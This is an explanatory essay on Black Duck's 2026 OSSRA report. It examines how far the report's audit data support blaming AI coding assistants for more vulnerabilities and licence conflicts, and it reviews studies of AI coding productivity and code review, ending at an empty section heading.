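# The 2026 OSSRA report: AI-written code and the control of open source and intellectual property

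## Open source in commercial software, and what the report said

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute its source code. Most commercial programs contain a good deal of it. Black Duck, an American company that sells security-testing tools and audits of other companies' code, publishes a yearly report on the risks this brings, the Open Source Security and Risk Analysis (OSSRA). The eleventh edition, the *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026), or OSSRA 2026, draws on audits of 947 commercial codebases that customers submitted between November 2024 and October 2025. A codebase here means all the source code a customer submits for one audit, and it may contain several separate projects. Black Duck reported sharp rises in security flaws and licence problems and connected them with the spread of AI tools that write code.

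### Components and dependencies

A component is a piece of open-source software, usually a library, inside a larger program. A library is ready-made code for a particular job, such as drawing charts or encrypting messages. Using a library is quicker and cheaper than writing the code from scratch, and developers do it so routinely that programs often contain more borrowed code than original code. Almost a decade ago, Black Duck's auditors first found more open-source than proprietary code in the programs they examined, according to the firm's *2026 Open Source Risk in M&A by the Numbers* (2026), a paper for buyers of companies.

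Suppose a company sells an invoicing program, and its customers want their invoices as PDF files. A developer who would rather not learn the PDF format adds a library called pdf-writer. The developer enters its name and version in the project's manifest, the file that lists the components and versions the project uses, and a tool called a package manager downloads it from a public registry. To put text on a page, pdf-writer has to read font files, and it uses another library, font-reader, to do that. The package manager therefore downloads font-reader as well.

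In the invoicing program, pdf-writer is a direct dependency because the developer chose it. The other library, font-reader, is a transitive dependency, included because another component needs it, and the developer may never know it is there. It may have its own dependencies, which may have more. According to Black Duck, transitive dependencies make up 64% of the open-source components in a typical codebase. The company ships its transitive dependencies too, along with their flaws and licence terms.

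Some open source never appears in a manifest because a developer has copied a file, or a few lines, into the company's own code. A complete software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, would include this copied code, but few companies have one. Most of the firms whose code Black Duck audits before a sale cannot easily produce an SBOM, and the SBOMs that do exist are rarely accurate.

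### Known vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, for instance to read or alter private data or disable a system. It becomes a known vulnerability once someone records it publicly, usually under a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, such as CVE-2020-11023. Each CVE record names at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, and normally gives the type of flaw and the versions that fix it.

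The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the programme, according to MITRE's *CNA Registration Form*, and MITRE, an American non-profit, runs its secretariat. Other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign most of the numbers. There were more than 460 of them in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). Many are software suppliers that number the flaws in their own products; others are open-source projects, research groups or national response teams.

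Under the current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority with the closest connection to a product gets the first chance to assign a number, and very often that is the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and this authority declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root takes over. The Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, directs another authority to number it. (ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, became a Root in November 2025.)

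Under these rules, products that share the same flawed code share one CVE number, so a flaw in font-reader gets a single number however many programs contain the library. An authority that still cannot decide after an honest effort should lean towards assigning a number. The total number of recorded vulnerabilities therefore depends on how hard people look for flaws and how readily they record them, as well as on the quality of the software. A CVE number for font-reader also does not establish that anyone can attack the invoicing program through it, since the program may never run the flawed code.

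Known vulnerabilities also accumulate in code that nobody changes, because researchers keep finding flaws that were already there. The maintainers may fix a flaw quickly, but users of open source generally have to get the new version themselves, and many do not. The standard example is jQuery, an old and very common library for interactive web pages. Black Duck found several jQuery flaws with CVE numbers from 2015 to 2020, each in at least a quarter of the codebases, although patches had been available for years.

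### Licences

Copyright law in the United States and many other countries gives the author of a program exclusive rights to it by default. A company therefore needs the author's permission to use code, even if the code is publicly visible on the internet. An open-source licence grants that permission on certain conditions.

A permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0, requires little beyond attribution. Under the MIT licence, for example, the invoicing company would have to credit pdf-writer's authors, but could sell its own program and keep the source code secret. Companies often fail to give even this credit, because they do not know the component is in their software.

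A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes work derived from the code to do so on the same terms. Weak copyleft licences, such as the LGPL and the Mozilla Public License, largely limit this requirement to the component itself. If font-reader were under the LGPL and the company shipped an improved version, it would have to share the improvements but could keep the rest of the invoicing program closed. Strong copyleft licences, of which the GPL is the best known, can apply to the whole program. If font-reader were under the GPL, the company might have to release the source code of the entire invoicing product under the GPL, which few software vendors are willing to do.

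Black Duck takes a strict view of when licence duties apply. In a data sheet on its audits, it argues that a few copied lines of code are unlikely to introduce a security flaw, but that whoever copied them must still comply with the licence.

A licence conflict exists when a component's licence terms are incompatible with those of another component or with the way the product is distributed. The clearest example is the GPL library inside a closed product. This can happen without obvious carelessness, because the developer may have read pdf-writer's licence, found it permissive, and still received the GPL code as a dependency of pdf-writer.

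### Coding assistants and coding agents

A coding assistant is an AI tool that writes or changes code on request. It runs on a language model trained on very large amounts of text, including public source code. Early assistants mostly completed the line a developer was typing, but later ones write whole functions. If a developer asks for a button that saves an invoice as a PDF, the assistant might return forty lines of code, the first of which imports pdf-writer. The developer reads or skims the code and decides whether to keep it.

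A coding agent is a coding assistant that plans, edits files and runs commands by itself. Given the same request, an agent could add pdf-writer to the manifest, have the package manager install it, write the button, run the tests and fix whatever failed. The invoicing program would then have two new components, and possibly nobody at the company would have considered either one.

OSSRA 2026 names GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf among the tools in common use. It calls them all coding assistants, although some also work as agents. Customers had submitted all the audited code by October 2025, so the audit figures include no code written by agents in 2026.

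### Black Duck and the market for audits

The present company, Black Duck, was formerly the Software Integrity Group of the American technology firm Synopsys. Two investment firms, Clearlake Capital and Francisco Partners, completed their purchase of the group in October 2024, in a deal that Clearlake (2024) valued at up to $2.1 billion. They renamed it after its flagship product, which scans a program to list its components, their licences and their known vulnerabilities, a process called software composition analysis. The company also sells tools that search for flaws in code its customers have written themselves. Clearlake was still a backer in December 2026, when Black Duck (2026) named Balaji Yelamanchili as its new chief executive.

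Audits are a separate line of business, and the typical client is a company about to buy another company. Much of what the buyer pays for is code, and the buyer takes on any legal trouble in it. *The OSSRA report*, Black Duck's look back over ten years of the series, traces much of the early concern to one case, in which the network-equipment maker Cisco bought Linksys for half a billion dollars and inherited a lawsuit over GPL infringement.

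Sellers seldom let buyers read the source code before signing, because the code is what they are selling and the deal may still fall through. Instead, the seller uploads the code to outside auditors, who search it for open source and give the buyer a report listing components, licences and known vulnerabilities, often within a few weeks. A buyer who learns of a GPL component in time can insist that the seller remove it, negotiate a lower price, or have a third party hold some of the money in escrow until the matter is settled. Private equity firms commission the same audits, and Black Duck also audits for sellers who want to find problems before a bidder does.

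Black Duck thus makes its money from the problems that the OSSRA describes. The 2026 edition closes with a long section on the company's own products, including Signal, an AI-based checker designed to work inside coding assistants, which was then in early access. By September the company was offering Signal to users of Anthropic's assistant Claude, according to the press release in IT Business Net's *Black Duck Signal Debuts on the Claude Directory* (2026). Black Duck now also advertises audits of the security and quality of AI-generated code.

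Black Duck sells code checking, which is a good reason to be careful with the report's explanations, especially its message that companies check their code too little. It is a weak reason to distrust the raw counts, because paying clients rely on the same audits when they negotiate a price, and sloppy work would lose the firm business.

### The message of OSSRA 2026

Black Duck found open source in 98% of the commercial codebases it audited. The mean number of known vulnerabilities per codebase rose from 280 to 581 since the previous edition, and 68% of codebases had licence conflicts, the highest share in the series. The report also includes a survey result that only 24% of organisations check AI-written code for all four of intellectual property, licences, security and quality. Black Duck interprets these results to mean that AI has sped up the writing of software while checking has fallen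 behind.

Black Duck is less clear about how much of this it blames on AI. The company writes that the problems are "not caused by AI coding tools themselves" but by the scale and speed that the tools make possible. But if the tools produce the scale and the scale produces the problems, the tools are an indirect cause. Elsewhere in the same document, Black Duck concedes that it cannot attribute the trends to any single cause and notes that correlation is not causation.

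Black Duck attributes the rise in licence conflicts largely to the growing number of third-party dependencies. It also describes the danger of AI reproducing copyleft code, which Techzine's *AI code undermines control over open source and IP* presented as a major cause of the rise.

Still, the report suggests a chain of causes. Coding assistants let developers produce more code, and more code brings in more components, most of which nobody chose. Each component has its own record of flaws and its own licence, so known vulnerabilities and licence conflicts multiply. An assistant may also add copied code whose licence nobody can see. Companies do not expand their checks to match, and the faults end up in the finished product.

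Any link in this chain could be false even if the others were true. The invoicing company might write twice as much code with an assistant and add no new libraries. Its count of known vulnerabilities might double because researchers recorded more flaws in the libraries it already had. Black Duck's auditors did not record which code an AI had written, so their figures cannot establish these links. We need other evidence on whether coding assistants lead companies to produce more code, whether that code brings in more components, with more flaws and conflicts, and whether the companies' checks are too few to catch them.

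## How the audit was made and what it can show about AI

The figures in OSSRA 2026 come from Black Duck's audit business. Customers submitted code, usually because a company was for sale, and Black Duck later pooled the anonymised results. Black Duck did not design the audits to measure the effect of coding assistants, so what the results can show about these tools depends on whose code was submitted and what the auditors recorded about it.

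### Whose code Black Duck audited

Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 codebases from 17 industries. The auditors divided them into 2,843 projects and analysed each separately. The sample comes from 197 mergers and acquisitions and from audits that companies wanted for regulatory reasons or to assess their own risks. Companies that make business software, including programs that customers rent online, supplied 415 of the codebases.

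Black Duck says in its paper for buyers of companies that it generally audits software-heavy companies rather than enterprises that use software to support some other business. It adds that smaller companies often have no process for tracking open source, which is a low priority at the typical startup. Companies up for sale probably include many of these smaller companies. The sample would rarely include a bank's in-house payment system, which might look rather different. In its ten-year review of the series, Black Duck put open source at 70% to 75% of the code for technology companies in deals, and higher for internal enterprise applications.

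The 947 codebases also come from far fewer than 947 companies. Odence (2023), in *The M&A Open Source Risk Number*, described a codebase as roughly an application and noted that the auditors typically examine several per customer. In the latest audits, the average deal involved 3,550 open-source components, three times as many as the average codebase. Codebases from one seller tend to share developers and libraries, so they provide less information than the same number from unrelated companies. As a rough illustration, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about three points in a random sample of 947 and about seven points in one of 197. Black Duck publishes no margins of error, and its sample is not random.

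The companies also change from year to year, because a company usually enters the sample when someone wants to buy it. Black Duck attributes the energy sector's doubled representation in OSSRA 2026, and a significant fall in health care's, to the deal market. The number of audits follows that market too. In 2021, when acquisitions boomed, the auditors scanned 64% more codebases than the year before, according to Dark Reading's *80% of Software Codebases Contain at Least One Vulnerability* (2022). A rise in a figure from one edition to the next may therefore reflect a change in how companies write software or in which companies were for sale.

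### How the auditors find open source

Black Duck's *2025 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2025) describes the usual course of an audit. The customer hands over source code, compiled programs and anything else that belongs to the product. Automated tools search this material for open source, specialists review the results, and the customer receives an SBOM listing each component's licence and known vulnerabilities. Customers can decline the vulnerability check. In 2024, 901 of the 965 codebases went through it.

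The simplest part of the search is dependency analysis, in which the tools read the manifests and the package manager's records. In the invoicing program, this would find pdf-writer and font-reader. It would miss a library that a developer had copied into a folder without declaring it, so the tools also compare whole files with Black Duck's KnowledgeBase, a database of more than 10 million open-source projects. Snippet matching does the same for fragments of source code, to find cases where a developer copied only a few lines from a library. When the auditors have only a compiled program, they use binary analysis to search it for traces of known components.

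The auditors also run several hundred text searches. One example from Black Duck is a search for "copyright" within five words of "incorporated", excluding results that contain the seller's name. This can find another company's copyright notice deep in a file, and similar searches find web addresses that show where a developer got some code. When a fragment resembles open source, an auditor can compare the two passages and decide whether the match is real.

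None of these steps shows whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Suppose a coding assistant adds pdf-writer to the invoicing program and writes forty lines that use it. The manifest lists pdf-writer just as it would if a person had added it. If the forty lines are new, they match nothing in the database, and the auditors treat them as the company's own code. If the assistant has reproduced a passage from an open-source project, snippet matching may find it, but a developer could have pasted in the same passage by hand. Black Duck tells buyers that an audit will highlight code that an AI has copied "just as with human-written code".

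The company's other services do not identify AI-written code either. Synopsys, while it still owned the business, previewed a service that checks AI-written code for open-source snippets, but developers had to supply the code and already know that an AI wrote it. In a separate audit of the development process, Black Duck looks at a seller's use of AI. It also searches products for AI models, but a program written entirely by people can contain a speech-recognition model. OSSRA 2026 advises companies to keep their own records of which sections of code an AI generated.

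Black Duck therefore bases its case about AI on surveys and on how coding assistants work. Many organisations in the surveys report using assistants, but Black Duck does not match their answers to the audited codebases, so nobody can check whether heavy users had more components or more flaws. It also argues, for example, that a developer who accepts a block of AI-written code often does not ask whether a new library is necessary. This is a plausible reason to expect an effect, but it does not show how large the effect is.

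Widespread use of AI may not be enough to cause licence conflicts. In another Black Duck survey, 89.3% of organisations that make embedded software, the kind that runs inside cars and machines, had developers using AI assistants. Yet the audits found the lowest rates of licence conflicts in aerospace and vehicles, computer hardware and manufacturing, which all produce a good deal of embedded software. Black Duck attributes the low rates to careful vetting of components. Assistants might still have increased conflicts within each of these industries, since the comparison doesn't measure how the rates changed over time.

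### Components outside the package managers

The auditors found 84% of open-source components through package managers and manifests. Finding the other 16% required snippet matching, binary analysis or manual review. According to Black Duck, those components entered the code as copies of suppliers' libraries, compiled files without source, or snippets from AI assistants or from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

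In the average codebase, 16% is about 190 of 1,180 components. At most that many could have arrived as pasted AI code that the auditors could recognise. The real number might be far smaller, because developers were copying libraries and Stack Overflow answers long before they had AI assistants.

If assistants were pasting in increasing amounts of open-source code, the 16% share should be rising. The 2025 edition gives no matching percentage, so the share can't be compared directly with the year before. Black Duck wrote only that most open source came from package managers' repositories. The nine sources it listed add up to about 581,000 of nearly a million components, or somewhat under 60%, but the list omits Python's main repository, so this is only a lower limit.

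Synopsys' *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2024) reported that 77% of all scanned code originated in open source, however it got there. Because this figure does not measure how much code came through package managers, it cannot be used to show that the share outside them fell from 23% to 16%. Such a fall would be the opposite of what a surge of pasted AI code would produce.

Even a proper series would test only one route by which AI brings in open source. A coding agent that installs pdf-writer through the package manager adds to the 84%, while an assistant that reproduces some of its code adds to the 16%. If agents did a lot of both, the shares might hardly change.

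### The timing argument

Black Duck's main evidence from the audits is that codebases grew faster once coding assistants became common. GitHub Copilot, an early and popular assistant, was released to the general public in June 2022, and Black Duck says that it and its competitors were standard tools for millions of developers by late 2023. In a table covering five years of audits, the mean number of files per codebase rises from 24,094 in the 2022 edition to 29,332 in the 2024 edition and 84,499 in the 2026 edition.

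Black Duck describes this as a quadrupling in five years, but the increase is about 3.5-fold. The period is four years, because the audits behind the 2022 edition date from 2021. Most of the growth does come after 2023, as it must for the argument to hold.

But the codebases also came to contain more projects. Black Duck gives the number of projects for the last two editions, so we can calculate the mean number of files per project for those years. Multiplying the mean number of files per codebase by the number of codebases gives a total of about 46.7 million files in the 2025 edition and 80.0 million in the 2026 edition. The last column of the table divides these totals by the number of projects. The count of codebases for 2021 comes from Synopsys' *2022 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2022).

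| Edition | Period of audits | Codebases | Projects | Mean files per codebase | Mean files per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 2,409 | – | 24,094 | – |
| 2024 | 2023 | 1,067 | – | 29,332 | – |
| 2025 | 2024 | 965 | 1,658 | 48,415 | 28,179 |
| 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 | 947 | 2,843 | 84,499 | 28,147 |

Files per codebase rose by about 75% because the number of projects per codebase rose by about the same percentage, from 1.72 to 3.00. The average project did not grow. The largest number of projects in a single codebase rose from 21 to 50.

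A change in method may explain much of this. During 2024, Black Duck began splitting codebases into projects, one of several changes to how it evaluates and presents its audits. It may at the same time have started to count more code as a single codebase, which would raise the average number of files per codebase, though splitting alone would not. Suppose the invoicing company also sells a payroll program, and each program has 28,000 files. The average is 28,000 files if the auditors count two codebases, but 56,000 if they count the same code as one codebase with two projects.

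There are signs that this happened. In 2022, Synopsys defined a codebase as the code and libraries that make up an application or service, whereas OSSRA 2026 refers to customers' "overall" codebases, which the auditors then divide. The mean for 2023, before the change, was 29,332 files per codebase, close to the later figures per project. The 2024 average falls between the old level and the new one, as it should if the auditors switched during that year.

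One difficulty with this explanation is that, if the old codebases correspond to the new projects, Black Duck's auditors went from 1,067 analyses in 2023 to 2,843 two years later, yet the company mentions no such boom in its business. Perhaps each customer submitted more programs. Black Duck points to microservices, a design in which many small programs do the work of one large application. AI could also have helped companies write more programs, but these would have had to be the same size on average. That is a narrower claim than Black Duck's, which is that code is becoming ever larger and more complex.

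The component counts raise a similar doubt, because the five-year table does not match what the company published at the time. The table gives approximate means of 700 for the 2022 edition, 850 for the 2024 edition and 1,180 for the 2026 edition. The 2024 edition originally gave 526, and the press release in SemiWiki's *84% of codebases contained at least one known open source vulnerability* (2023) reported a rise from 528 in the 2022 edition to 595 in the 2023 edition. By these figures, the average codebase had no more components in 2023 than in 2021, although AI coding assistants had spread in the meantime. The mean then rose by 73% in 2024, to 911.

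The auditors changed their method that year, and Black Duck wrote that the new one identifies components and tracks dependencies more accurately. Some of the extra components may therefore have been present before but missed by earlier audits. The database used for matching also grew, from 7.8 million components in the 2025 edition to more than 10 million projects in the 2026 edition, although most of the additions are presumably obscure.

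The median is a better guide to the typical codebase than the mean, which a few enormous codebases can pull up. The median number of files rose 35% in the latest year, from 16,082 to 21,672, a substantial increase even if the wider unit accounts for part of it. But the 2025 edition gives earlier figures for what seems to be the same measure, labelled open-source files in an average application: 5,386 in 2020, 11,858 in 2022 and 16,082 in 2024. Growth was fastest in the first two years, at 48% a year, when Copilot was new or not yet on general release, and then slowed to 16% a year over the next two.

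A year before OSSRA 2026, Black Duck looked back over the series and attributed a quadrupling of file counts in five years to package managers such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. It expected that AI "might eventually play a bigger role" in the findings. OSSRA 2026 again reports a quadrupling in five years, but attributes it to AI-assisted development and microservices.

The age of the code is also a problem, as Black Duck acknowledges, because companies built these codebases over many years. A codebase from the 2026 edition contains roughly one more year of AI-assisted work than a similar one from the 2025 edition. To explain the rise in the mean number of files, that year of work would have to add about 36,000 files to the average codebase, three quarters as many as it already had. This is possible, since most of the files come from open source and a developer can add a large library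 with one command. But the mean number of components rose by only 30%.

Coding assistants may well have contributed to the growth, but the file counts could look much the same if they had not. A better test would compare companies that use assistants heavily with similar companies that use them little. Black Duck might be able to try this comparison for sellers that commission both a code audit and an audit of their development process, because the process audit covers AI use.

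### From the report to the headline

Black Duck blames AI more strongly in the captions of OSSRA 2026 than in the running text. In the text, AI-assisted development is "one factor among several", but under the file counts Black Duck writes that the growth was "driven by AI-assisted development velocity and microservices complexity". Anyone who looks only at the charts will come away with a causal claim that the text does not support.

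In its announcement of the report, Black Duck (2026) went further and wrote that the growth in files and components "is directly linked to widespread adoption of AI tools". It left out the other factors that the full report lists and the report's warning that correlation is not causation.

The announcement also puts the share of components from outside package managers at 17%, compared with 16% in the full report, and the share of organisations using coding assistants at 85%, compared with 67%. The larger gap seems to be a matter of definition, because the full report's survey table shows 67% of respondents using assistants at least a few times a month and another 18% using them rarely, for experiments.

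The claim about licences grew stronger in the same way. In the full report, Black Duck only warns that assistants can copy copyleft code. In the announcement, it says such copying "partly" drives the rise in licence conflicts. Techzine then called the copying "a major cause", under the headline "AI code undermines control over open source and IP". The audits had not identified any AI-written code, and neither the announcement nor the article gave new evidence for the stronger wording.

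Other coverage stayed closer to the report. SC Media's *Open-source vulnerabilities per codebase surge by 107%* (2026) described AI as a likely driver of the growth in code and one of many factors in the rise in vulnerabilities. It also reported that Linux maintainers had begun to record many more flaws. Saumitra Das, an engineering executive at the security company Qualys, told the outlet that the high count was largely due to transitive dependencies "inherited multiple layers deep".

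## Whether coding assistants make teams more productive

Black Duck's argument assumes that coding assistants make teams more productive, which its audits did not measure. Higher productivity could mean that developers write more code, that they finish a task in less time, or that the company delivers more working software. Suppose a developer at the invoicing company could write the PDF button by hand in three hours and 150 lines, and an assistant produces it in ten minutes and 400 lines. The company has more code, and the developer has saved almost three hours. But if a colleague then needs two extra hours to check the code, and the developer spends another hour repairing it, customers get the button no sooner.

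Black Duck's causal argument depends more on the amount of code than on the benefit to customers, because a library brings its flaws and its licence into a product even if nobody uses the feature that needs it. But the argument applies only to code that reaches the product, and some code never does.

Researchers can track code as it moves from developers to users. Developers save their changes in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. From time to time the team publishes a release, a numbered version for users. Counts of lines and commits measure how much code developers produce, while counts of releases and completed tasks come closer to measuring finished work.

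### What executives and developers report

Black Duck published its own productivity figures in *The State of AI-Powered Software Development*, based on a survey from March 2026. It paid the research firm UserEvidence to question 831 people at organisations with at least 500 employees, most of them technology companies. The survey therefore covers a later period than the audits, and probably larger companies.

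Of the respondents, 92% said that coding assistants had improved productivity and the speed of releases, and 58% called the improvement major. On average, they estimated that the assistants saved each developer eight hours a week. Fifty-three percent said that AI had increased their volume of code by more than 25% in the past year, and 11% said by more than 50%.

Black Duck describes the respondents as software engineers and operations professionals, but 52% were executives or senior leaders. Only 13%, about 108 people, were technical contributors such as developers and architects, so the eight hours are mostly managers' estimates of other people's time. Among top executives, 74% reported a major improvement, compared with 38% of technical contributors, and 48% rated the quality of AI-written code excellent, compared with 8% of technical contributors. Executives may not see the problems or,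 as Black Duck also suggests, their teams may fix the faults before the code reaches them.

Respondents also said that AI-written code is held up by manual review (52%), security testing (51%), rework (48%) and repeated prompting (41%). Black Duck concludes that such bottlenecks "largely negate" the gains. This is hard to reconcile with the 92% who reported a net improvement, and the survey didn't measure anything that could resolve the conflict.

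### Trials of the time saved

Developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reported that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

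The trial randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, and people who know a project that well have less to gain from help, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The mistaken self-assessments are still a good reason to discount the eight hours.

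METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

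But METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers. The time records were unreliable too, since developers often worked on something else while a coding agent was running. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

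Other experiments have been more favourable. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites three randomised field experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, in which AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 16 comparisons and finds an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). If productivity follows a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift an average programmer above about 63% of colleagues who work without AI.

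But the average obscures real differences between the studies, which, rather than chance, account for nearly all the variation among the 16 results. The studies also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in the literature, of which a typical study uses five.

### From more code to finished software

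Company records avoid some of these problems, because they show what developers did over months of ordinary work. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without an agent, based on the output of engineers who used neither. The adopters merged 24% more than the estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

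The gain lasted through the four months of the study, whereas an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month. The engineers had used older versions of Copilot for years, so this gain was in addition to any benefit they already got from those. Engineers decided for themselves whether to adopt, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, but the same calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 showed no effect. A more serious limitation is that anyone can merge more pull requests by making each one smaller. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also point out that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

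*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to see how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in private. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, and compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. It measured finished work by the number of issues resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use.

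Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. The new figures in the table come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), which took them from the update.

| Study | Tools | Lines of code | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete | +228% | – | Releases +10% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +65% | Releases +20% |
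| Chen and Stratton, August | Assistants | +12% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) | No significant change |
| Chen and Stratton, August | Agents | +30% | +23% | No significant change |
| Chen and Stratton, November, from Woodruff | Agents | +44% | +36% | Issues +14% (borderline) |

The studies differ widely on how much code output increases, but in both the gain is smaller by the time software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, low enough that even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only a limited amount unless people also did more of the later work.

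The study also covers four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from the middle of 2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Neither the GitHub records nor the marketplaces cover software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is much of what Black Duck audits.

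The firms in Chen and Stratton's data are closer to that. In August their estimates ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, and by November the central estimate was 14%. Agents may have become more useful, but the set of firms also changed. A shift to bigger tasks does not seem to have hidden a larger gain, since Chen and Stratton found no change in the predicted time an engineer would need for an average issue.

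At the companies that use AI most, the volume of code has grown much faster. One organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) went from about four million lines of AI-written code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and its representative had no idea what the increase was worth. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers from this that coding agents at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the inference.

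### Review and rework

In the November data, much of the extra code waits for a reviewer. According to Woodruff, the time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56% after firms adopted agents, and reviewers left 39% more comments on each change. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 23% less labour on writing code and 43% more on reviewing it. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had expected reviewers to approve the code without careful review, but now thinks they catch many of the faults and send the code back. But firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably more careful than most, and a count of bug reports can miss serious failures.

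In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since their teams adopted AI tools, and 45% said that review capacity was their biggest bottleneck (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. AI review may not relieve the bottleneck much. In a Microsoft study of 2,590 developers, those who used AI review had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who did not, according to an AI-written article (Pipeline Mag, 2026, *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds*).

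Some of the repair work comes after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers change agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that their changes to it more often correct a fault than adapt the code to a new need. Using an agent may also leave people with a weaker understanding of the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which people with a coding agent did better on a first task but understood the code less well. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage was gone.

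Open-source maintainers face the same problem with less money. They decide which outside contributions to accept, and AI has made contributions very easy to write. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, say some of the new submissions are poor, and that even if the quality improves, a person still has to assess each one. AI also does some useful work for these projects. Google says its agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025.

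Nobody has good figures for the load on open source as a whole. Public GitHub records suggest that a lot of agent-written code gets little attention. One study cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* found no record of a human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Review seems to be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects that received pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Many of these pull requests probably came from a project's own developers, so the figures don't measure how much unsolicited code maintainers receive. If the maintainer of pdf-writer spends every evening rejecting bad submissions, flaws in the library may go unrepaired for longer, and the invoicing company will ship them.

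### The port of Bun

Human review need not delay the work if a computer can check the result. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were making Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May.

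Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Up to about 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. The new version also went into real use, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in an ordinary installation of Claude Code.

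Few software projects are like this one. Nobody had to decide what to build, because the new program had to do exactly what the old one did. Bun also had automatic tests with more than a million checks, which worked just as well on the Rust version, and most companies have no comparable tests. Sumner was using a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so it had an interest in a good result.

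Even the saving of three engineers' time is partly hypothetical, since, according to Sumner, the team would never have attempted the port without AI. The port added about a million lines to the shared code but was designed to change Bun's behavior as little as possible. Output would therefore appear to rise hugely if measured in lines of code, but hardly at all if measured in new features.

### How much larger a codebase becomes

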